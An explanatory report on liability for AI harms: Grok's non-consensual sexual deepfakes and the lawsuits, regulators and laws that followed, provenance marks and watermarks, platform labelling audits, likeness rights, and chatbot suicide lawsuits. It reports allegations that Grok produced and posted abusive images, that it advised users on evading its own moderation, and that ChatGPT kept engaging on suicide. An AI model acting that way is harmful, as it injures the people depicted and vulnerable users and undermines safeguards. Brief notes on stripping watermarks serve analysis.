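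X blamed the people typing the requests. In early January its safety account announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) carried the statement). Musk's own behaviour made this harder to accept. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recalls that he had joined in the fad by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and had called the result "perfect". (CSAM is short for child sexual abuse material.)

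Police did arrest users. In July xAI said in a court filing that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but police didn't necessarily ignore the rest. Many reports may concern the same person or someone in another country, and investigations take months.

Enforcement also depends on what companies include in their reports. A girl from Wyoming, suing as Jane Doe 4, says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. Her lawsuit alleges that xAI's report to NCMEC contained only the original, innocent photograph, and that the company did not answer when investigators asked for the generated images and the IP address that could have identified him. If that is right, the criminal approach failed where it relied on the company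 to provide evidence.

### Victims sue xAI, and xAI sues a user

The victims' lawsuits seek to hold xAI responsible for what its product made. Three women began a class action that has since added Jane Doe 4 and one other plaintiff. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the suit also names Stability AI. The plaintiffs accuse that company of releasing an image model without adequate safeguards and later weakening stronger ones after users complained. In July a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Having to sue under their own names would repeat part of the harm for many victims.

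The writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh sued under hers in November. She alleges that Grok answered requests under a photograph of her by posting sexualised versions, some with her hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her claim that when she complained, X hid the pictures from her but left them visible to everyone else. The incident took place in January, before the 48-hour duty applied. In an earlier experiment, X had ignored reports of non-consensual nudity but acted on copyright complaints about similar images.

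In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is also suing. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's privacy. This defence is based on the idea that the harm lies in deceiving viewers, but most victims describe humiliation instead. An image can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake, so labelling does little for victims.

On 14 July xAI sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reports that xAI accused him of a "calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool and asked for damages and a permanent ban. xAI also relies on a clause in its terms of service under which users agree to cover its costs if their conduct gets it sued. On that reading, a man who abused children would have to reimburse xAI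 for any damages it had to pay them.

He is unlikely to have much money, so the suit is probably most useful to xAI as a way to present itself as another of his victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, contrasts this account with the victims' suits, in which they argue the opposite. Both accounts can be partly right. Someone who feeds a child's photograph into a program to abuse her is plainly guilty, but his guilt does not show that the program had reasonable safeguards.

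Grok is also hard to treat as an ordinary tool because its own account posted the images on X. With a typical app, the user makes the image and then posts it, so he is the publisher. The Take It Down Act punishes a person who "knowingly" publishes, and no employee of xAI knew about any particular picture. A user who typed the request might argue that he published nothing. Courts may well reject that argument, but the legislators who wrote the Act were thinking of people who post the images themselves.

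### Regulators and state attorneys general

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X in January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still issuing updates on the Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

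The European Commission also opened proceedings in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle argues that the Act should have helped prevent the episode, and that if its enforcers cannot act in a case about child abuse, they will struggle with more disputed kinds of content. French prosecutors came closest to treating the company as a criminal suspect. They added the images to an existing investigation of X and searched its Paris offices in February.

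On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that both relied on their consumer protection laws, accusing the company of promising safeguards it did not have. (SpaceX bought xAI in February and later renamed it.) Neither state used criminal law or the Take It Down Act. Virginia also alleges that limiting the image features to paying subscribers let the company profit from the abuse without stopping it, and that Grok advised users on getting past its own moderation.

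Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, described the harm as a design decision, saying that Grok's missing safeguards were "considered a feature, not a bug" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replied that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to evade its protections, and that it had since tightened them. Reuters had found in February that Grok still produced sexualised images after new restrictions, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented.

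Consumer law may not count the people depicted in deepfakes as victims. In the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the people wronged are the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled about safety. A girl whose stepfather uploads her photograph may never have had an account. She could still benefit, because both states want injunctions as well as money. According to the newsletter Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), an injunction could outlast the argument over penalties, and its wording would determine how much freedom the engineers have in choosing the fix.

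| Action | Who has to answer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Users | At least 244 by mid-July, on xAI's count |
| Victims' lawsuits | xAI and X | More than a dozen filed |
| xAI's own lawsuits | Users | At least two filed |
| Ofcom case | X | Opened in January, latest update in October |
| European Commission case | X | Opened in January, no final decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, xAI and X | Filed on 23 November |
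| Minnesota's ban | Makers and hosts of tools | On hold since 2 October |

### Minnesota bans the tools

Minnesota legislators decided that punishing users was not enough. They almost unanimously passed a law that prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person showing an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500,000 and a right for victims to sue. Unlike a removal duty, the ban applies before an image exists, and it makes the company that can block the request responsible.

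xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It objected that the definition of "intimate part" is broad enough to include body parts that people routinely show in public, according to MTSU's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*. The company also has support from people who dislike it. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a page of posts on the Techdirt site, thinks that such apps deserve public shunning but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI too (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The federal government is therefore prosecuting people who publish these images while opposing a state that wants to fine the companies whose tools make them.

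A harder legal question is whether a company should be liable for images it neither knew about nor intended. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes the law as one of strict liability, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. A firm that blocked 99,999 of every 100,000 forbidden requests could still owe up to $500,000 for the one image that got through. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book unless he knew something of its contents, because booksellers would otherwise sell only what they had personally inspected. An AI company might likewise block harmless medical or artistic images to be safe. The counterargument is that xAI has more control over the result than a bookseller does, because its model makes the picture, while a bookseller passes on what others wrote.

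No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos is constitutional. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, relying mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October, after the ban had been in force for two months, a federal appeals court put it on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

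Europe now also bans AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images. The amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties introduced the ban, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. The new ban has one advantage over the Digital Services Act in that it covers small apps as well as the largest platforms.

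### Classmates, offenders abroad and false complaints

Critics of the crime frame point out that many offenders are children. In 2024, a youth court gave a year's probation and classes on equality and responsible use of technology to 15 of the boys who had made fake nudes of about twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. The same conduct by an adult could mean prison. A criminal law written for malicious adults is poorly suited to a 14-year-old who thought it was a joke, and a girl who fears that reporting him will ruin his life may say nothing. But youth courts can set mild penalties, as the Spanish one did, and calling the act a crime makes it harder for a school to dismiss it as a prank. Prevention probably depends more on schools than on prosecutors, and the Take It Down Act gives schools no duties.

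Other offenders are anonymous or live abroad. For years Telegram did not cooperate with Korean police, but it began to answer their requests after the 2024 scandal. Its data helped them catch the leader of a large sexual exploitation ring. A Seoul court sentenced him to life in November 2025 for crimes that included fake images. Foreign companies can become more helpful under pressure, although a small site with a hidden owner has less to lose than Telegram. San Francisco's city attorney used a different method. In 2024 he sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under California's unfair competition law, and at least ten of the sites went offline or blocked users in the state.

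The strongest objection to the 48-hour rule is that people can use it to censor. A platform risks a fine if it keeps a lawful image but is safe from liability if it deletes the image in good faith. The Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for the person whose post is removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would rely on automated filters and delete lawful material, including journalism and consensual adult content. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal part but opposed the removal rules for similar reasons. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online.

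Defenders answer that the rule covers only intimate images, that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that a victim cannot wait nine months for a platform to decide. A wrongly deleted post usually does less damage than a fake nude left online, but that doesn't justify leaving out an appeal. Congress could have let the poster challenge a removal while the image stayed down, with little harm to victims. Publishing the number of requests would also show whether abuse of the rule is common.

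### The DEFIANCE Act

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim gets money only if prosecutors win a conviction and the court orders the offender to pay. Since 2022 federal law has let people sue over the sharing of real intimate images, but it was unclear whether that right covered fakes. The DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill from senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, would let victims sue anyone who knowingly shared a sexual fake, asked for one, or made or kept one in order to share it. They could claim $150,000 without proving a specific loss, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

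A civil suit has advantages over a prosecution because the victim decides whether to bring it, has to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, and receives any money awarded. But she must know who made the image and find a lawyer, and she gets money only if the defendant can pay, which a classmate usually can't.

The bill may not cover tool makers either. A defendant must have known that the person depicted did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. The user who requested the image will often meet that standard. A company could argue that it knew nothing about any particular image, though that would be harder to maintain after months of public complaints.

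The Senate passed the bill without objection in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, while the Grok images were in the news. The House must pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

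## Can labels or likeness rights deal with deceptive deepfakes?

Unlike a sexual deepfake, a deceptive one works only if somebody believes it, and it can wrong both the person it fools and the person it imitates. In early 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent thieves about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

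Fraud was a crime long before deepfakes, but police rarely catch thieves who work from abroad. Prosecution can fail even when the person responsible is known. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the New Hampshire calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in June 2025.

Legislators can't simply ban realistic fakes, because film studios, advertisers and satirists also make them. Companies and governments have mostly chosen an engineering remedy, marking AI-made content so people can recognise it. In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House they would develop such marks. The main alternative, from the rights frame, gives people ownership of their own face and voice.

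### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is a record of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that runs it. Companies show the data to the public as "Content Credentials". It works as follows:

1. The tool that makes a picture writes a list of statements about it, such as the tool's name and the fact that AI generated the picture.
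2. The tool computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the list. A hash is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one pixel.
3. The tool signs the list with a secret key. A certificate ties that key to a company.
4. The tool stores the signed list, called a manifest, in the file.
5. A checking program recomputes the hash and tests the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the list, the check fails.

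An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest referring to the old one, so the file carries its own history.

The signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene happened. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

Removing the data is easier than forging it. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and many websites discard the manifest when they compress an upload. A picture without a manifest could be a real photograph from an older camera, a fake whose maker stripped the data, or the output of a tool that never wrote any, such as a model run on a home computer.

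### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple example, a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and the generator makes that pixel one step brighter or darker to match. The change is too small for people to see.

To find the watermark, a detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds everything up. In an unmarked picture, the terms mostly cancel out. If brightness in a million-pixel picture typically varies by 50 steps, the total will typically be about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 above or below zero. The watermark adds 1 to every term, or 1,000,000 in total, which is 20 times as much and far too large to be chance. Changing a single pixel would make a hash fail, but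 the watermark is still detectable after someone crops away three quarters of the picture, because it adds 250,000 against a typical total of 25,000.

Cropping also shifts the pixels, so the simple detector would need to realign them with the key. Practical systems such as Google's SynthID use trained neural networks to choose the changes and detect them after resizing and compression.

A determined forger can still remove the mark. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed that adding random noise to a picture and then having a generative model clean it up removes marks of this kind, while leaving the picture looking much the same. Someone who downloads an open image model may only need to delete the line of code that adds the watermark.

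Detection involves a trade-off too. If a company publishes its detector, forgers can keep editing a picture until the detector stops responding, but if the company keeps it private, nobody else can check. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found detectors from six of the thirteen companies it looked at in August 2026 and fooled all but one of the detectors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the files themselves.

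### What happened to marked files on real platforms

Several groups have tested labelling from start to finish by making AI content with well-known tools, posting it and counting the labels. Indicator ran the first large test in autumn 2025 and repeated it the next spring. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with more tools and fewer files than Indicator's, in which each post was checked after 24 hours.

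| Test | What the testers posted | Share that got an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
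| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools, in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%). Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, X 7 of 17 |

Labelling seems to be improving, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Instagram's rise from 14 to 82 percent, for example, is partly due to the tests using different tools.

In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried marks that free checking tools could find, so clever forgery does not explain many of the failures. TikTok says it reads C2PA data, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, which carried that data. In March, Indicator reported that Meta's own image generator did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. The generator used a different industry tag. IPTC, the standards body behind that tag, noted that Instagram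 recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Platforms also removed most of the original marks, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they downloaded their own posts again. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for, which include SynthID, remained. That is good evidence for using watermarks and metadata together, since the watermark can survive when a platform removes the metadata. The Washington Post had earlier posted one marked video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only one told viewers that it was AI-made.

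These tests show what happens when nobody tries to hide anything. To find out what viewers see, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among 400 posts found through search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers often struggled to agree on what counted as a deepfake. They also probably missed the most convincing fakes, so the true labelling rate may be lower. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views.

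### What viewers do with a label

Labelling only a third of deepfakes can make the rest more believable. In that sample, about one post in nine was a deepfake, and among posts without a label the figure was still about one in thirteen. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a video is real. Studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people rely on it anyway, since labels can increase belief in misleading fakes that lack them. Labels can also reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI.

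Even an accurate label may not undo the harm. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found in 2026 that deepfake videos still influenced people who had seen a warning. Other researchers have found that posts with AI labels get less engagement, which gives honest creators a reason not to add them.

Labels are probably more useful to journalists, fact-checkers and platforms, who can use them to trace or filter content, than to someone scrolling through a feed. They help very little for a worker on a live video call, where there may be no file to check and no platform to show a label.

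### Marking duties in Europe and California

Most labelling of AI-generated content was voluntary until the EU's AI Act began requiring it on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers, the companies that supply generative systems, must put machine-readable marks in the output. Deployers, those who use the systems, must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake.

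Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Those that fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A voluntary code explains how to comply. It generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The published list did not include xAI or Midjourney, which must still obey the law.

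The Act leaves two large gaps. Its duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that may cover much of what appears on social media. The Act also does not require platforms to show labels, and the Digital Services Act lists them only as one measure that the largest platforms can take against serious risks. A platform can therefore delete the mark that the law required an AI company to add.

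Companies that advertise can't claim to be acting privately, but few of them seem to disclose their use of AI. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI checked ads from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram. Of the 3,379 files it flagged as containing AI media, two had a disclosure. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, its detector may make mistakes, and not every AI-made ad is a deepfake. Still, the gap between flagged and disclosed files is too wide for detector errors to explain most of it.

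California's 2024 AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed hidden marks in the output, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add such data to what they record.

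The platform duty directly addresses the failures found in the audits. Indicator's testers could check compliance by posting marked files and looking for the labels, so this duty is much easier to enforce than a general promise to fight deception. But California's law, like Europe's, depends on files already carrying a mark.

### California's election laws in court

California also tried to restrict deceptive political fakes directly. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advert in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own qualifications. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. In September he signed two laws that applied around elections:

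- AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive fakes about candidates and elections after a complaint, and to label others.
- AB 2839 let candidates, and even people who had merely received a deceptive election fake, sue those who had knowingly spread it.

Kohls sued, as did X and the satirical website Babylon Bee. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. He held that Section 230 barred AB 2655 because the law made platforms responsible for their users' posts. He did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

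AB 2839 failed on free-speech grounds. American courts do not deny a statement protection merely because it is false, and they give speech about candidates especially strong protection. A state that restricts such speech must show that it had no less restrictive way to reach its goal. When Mendez first blocked most of the law in 2024, he called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and pointed out that critics can answer a false video with speech of their own.

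The law let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer at least as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the disclaimer would have filled the screen. A labelling rule can therefore also count as a restriction on speech if the label ruins the satire.

The best argument for the laws is that a convincing fake released the night before an election leaves no time for an answer. But their restrictions began 120 days before a vote, and politicians could use them against people who mocked them. A law limited to lies about how and when to vote would have a better chance in court, and it would cover the Biden call in New Hampshire but not the Harris video.

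### Owning a face or a voice

Denmark's government proposed a likeness right in June 2025, with support from about nine in ten members of parliament. Its draft amendment to the copyright act would make it unlawful to share a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Performers would get a similar right over imitations of their performances. The draft exempts satire and parody, unless the imitation is misinformation that could cause serious harm. The government aimed for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026.

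Under the Danish right, a person could demand that a platform remove an imitation, and could claim compensation from whoever shared it. EU law gives the demand force, because a platform is not liable for illegal content it does not know about but risks liability if it ignores a proper notice. Since the imitation itself would be illegal, the person would not have to prove fraud or defamation first.

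Critics object that copyright protects what people create, and people don't create their own faces. Privacy law seems a better fit. But copyright has a practical advantage because platforms already have staff and forms for handling copyright complaints, which is probably why those complaints worked in the experiment on X mentioned earlier.

The American version, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. The 2026 bill is its fourth appearance in about three years (Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). It includes exemptions for parody, news and documentaries, and a procedure for people who think a platform has wrongly removed their work (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). The right could last up to 70 years after death, with damages from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000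 for online services that do not comply (Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026)).

The person imitated could sue whoever made or shared the replica, and could demand that a platform remove it. A toolmaker would be liable only if its product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas. A voice-cloning app built to impersonate celebrities might qualify, but a general chatbot that also clones voices probably would not.

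Because the right is property, people can license it. According to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. These limits matter to a young singer whose first record contract may include rights to her voice as well as her songs. They also show that the entertainment industry's problems shaped the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it, and one provision protects record labels that have contracts with artists.

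The main free-speech objection is that a platform would risk more by keeping a disputed post than by deleting a lawful one, which critics also say of the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule. NetChoice, a technology industry group, predicts that platforms would remove too much and that creators would find the appeal procedure unworkable. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, perhaps because they already have systems for handling copyright claims, while smaller rivals would have to build them. Having an appeal procedure is still an improvement on the Take It Down Act, which has none. But wrongful removals would probably be more common than under that Act, because it is much harder to judge whether a video is parody than whether it shows a naked person.

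The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, but Ted Cruz, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns, mostly about speech. On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Cruz, who had introduced the Take It Down Act, blocked it (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)). Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

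### Who has to do the work

| Approach | Toolmaker | Platform | Viewer | Person imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duties | Marks all output | No direct duty to label | Has to notice the label and interpret it | Gets no new claim |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Marks output and offers a detector | From 2027, reads, shows and keeps the marks | Has to notice the label and interpret it | Gets no new claim |
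| California's election laws, struck down | No duty | Removes or labels after a complaint | Could sue as a recipient | Could sue, if a candidate |
| Denmark's draft | No duty | Removes after a notice | No role | Finds the fake, reports it and claims compensation |
| NO FAKES Act, not passed | Liable only if the tool is mainly for unauthorised replicas | Removes after a notice | No role | Finds the fake, reports it and sues |

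Suppose a retired teacher loses her savings after watching a fake video of a well-known investor on a social network. The thieves made it with an open model that adds no marks, so neither the EU's rules nor California's would have produced a warning. Under the NO FAKES Act, the investor could have the video removed and sue those responsible if he could find them. The teacher would have no claim under the Act, because it would protect only his likeness.

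The thieves also had to buy an ad and receive a payment, and the companies that handled those steps are much easier to find than the thieves. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods. Checking who pays for an ad would stop some fraud whether or not the video is a deepfake. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of payment fraud, up to £85,000, without anyone having to show how the thieves deceived them.

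## Who is held responsible when a chatbot user dies by suicide?

When someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the parties involved are mainly the person who died, the people around them and the company that runs the chatbot. That is fewer than in a deepfake scam, which usually involves a platform, an advertiser and a bank. Since 2024, American families have sued the makers of two chatbots, Character.AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mostly arguing that the chatbots are defective products. The companies reject that description, and state officials have described the chatbots in other ways.

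Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no jury had decided one of these cases by early December 2026. Most of what is public about the conversations comes from the families' court filings. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988. Many other countries have similar helplines.)

### Five accounts of the same death

| Account | Who puts it forward | Who would have to answer | What would follow |
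|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Most of the families | The company | Damages, and pressure to redesign |
| Protected speech | Character.AI and OpenAI | Nobody, in most cases | The court dismisses the claim |
| Misuse | OpenAI | The user | No damages, or lower ones |
| Unlicensed therapy | Illinois legislators and some plaintiffs | Whoever offers the service | Bans and fines |
| Crime | Florida's attorney general, and families who cite criminal statutes | The company or its executives | Prosecution, or a stronger civil claim |

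The families argue that the company's design choices made the program dangerous. In a petition to coordinate the California cases, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), their lawyers object to features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and availability at any hour, which can crowd out other people.

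Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive what the program writes, much as they have a right to read a novel. Courts have protected artists on similar grounds. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

OpenAI has relied more on misuse, arguing that it is not responsible when a user breaks its terms and gets around its safeguards.

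Supporters of the therapy account compare the chatbot with a counsellor, who needs training and a licence in most places. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy made a related argument, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned a reduction in her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The crime framing also starts by comparing the chatbot to a person. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by phone and text, to end his life. A company's chatbot can produce similar messages, but it has no guilty state of mind, and usually nobody at the company knew about the conversation.

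### What a family has to prove

Product-liability law varies between states, but most of the ChatGPT cases are in California. A family there has to show that:

1. ChatGPT is a product.
2. Its design was defective, or it lacked a warning about a risk that OpenAI knew of or could have known of.
3. The defect or missing warning was a substantial factor in the death.

California has two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other, the family must show that the design contributed to the death, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test helps families a great deal because the company holds most of the evidence about its design. Liability is strict under both tests, so the family doesn't have to prove carelessness.

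A chatbot can be a "substantial factor" in a death without being the only cause. A jury can find that someone was already ill and that the chatbot also contributed, and then divide the blame. If it put a family's loss at $5 million and assigned 40 percent of the fault to the person who died, the family would receive $3 million. Misuse defeats the claim completely only if the company could not have foreseen it and it was the real cause of the death.

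The first item on the list could decide many cases, because strict liability applies to products but not to services. A patient injured by a defective scalpel can recover from its maker without proving carelessness, but a patient injured by a surgeon's mistake must prove that the surgeon was careless. OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable for the contents of a mushroom guide, after two people relied on it and became seriously ill. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, which the company could change without banning any idea.

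If families lose this argument, they can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge held that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, but let young users sue for negligence instead.

Section 230, which shields online services that carry other people's content, would be a much bigger obstacle because it applies however careless the service was. A company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's own words. But the law counts anyone who helped to create the content as its provider, and OpenAI's model wrote the replies. Even social media companies, which mostly show posts by other people, have had trouble with this defence in California. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a state judge rejected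 it again in November 2025 and sent three cases over young users' mental health to trial.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders.

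On 21 May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in it. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, she also kept Google and the founders in the case.

The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech until a later stage, when she would have had more evidence. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, she let Character.AI rely on its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Many accounts describe a broader ruling, including Tech Justice Law's summary, which states that the outputs "are not protected speech".

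She also did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death. Section 230 didn't come up, because Character.AI had not relied on it in its motion to dismiss.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They did not publish the terms. The settlement spared the families years of appeals and having their children's private messages read out in court. But it meant that no higher court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind other judges.

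### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. He died in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the company's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

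In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide twice in the year before Adam's death, telling the model to keep talking where it would earlier have refused. In Deborah Stone's terms, their causal story changed from inadvertent to intentional. The change could also increase the damages, since juries can punish a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

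OpenAI answered in November, denying that it caused the death and blaming, at least in part, Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred users under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI also said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the program had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Its other defences included Section 230. Jay Edelson, the parents' lawyer, replied that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

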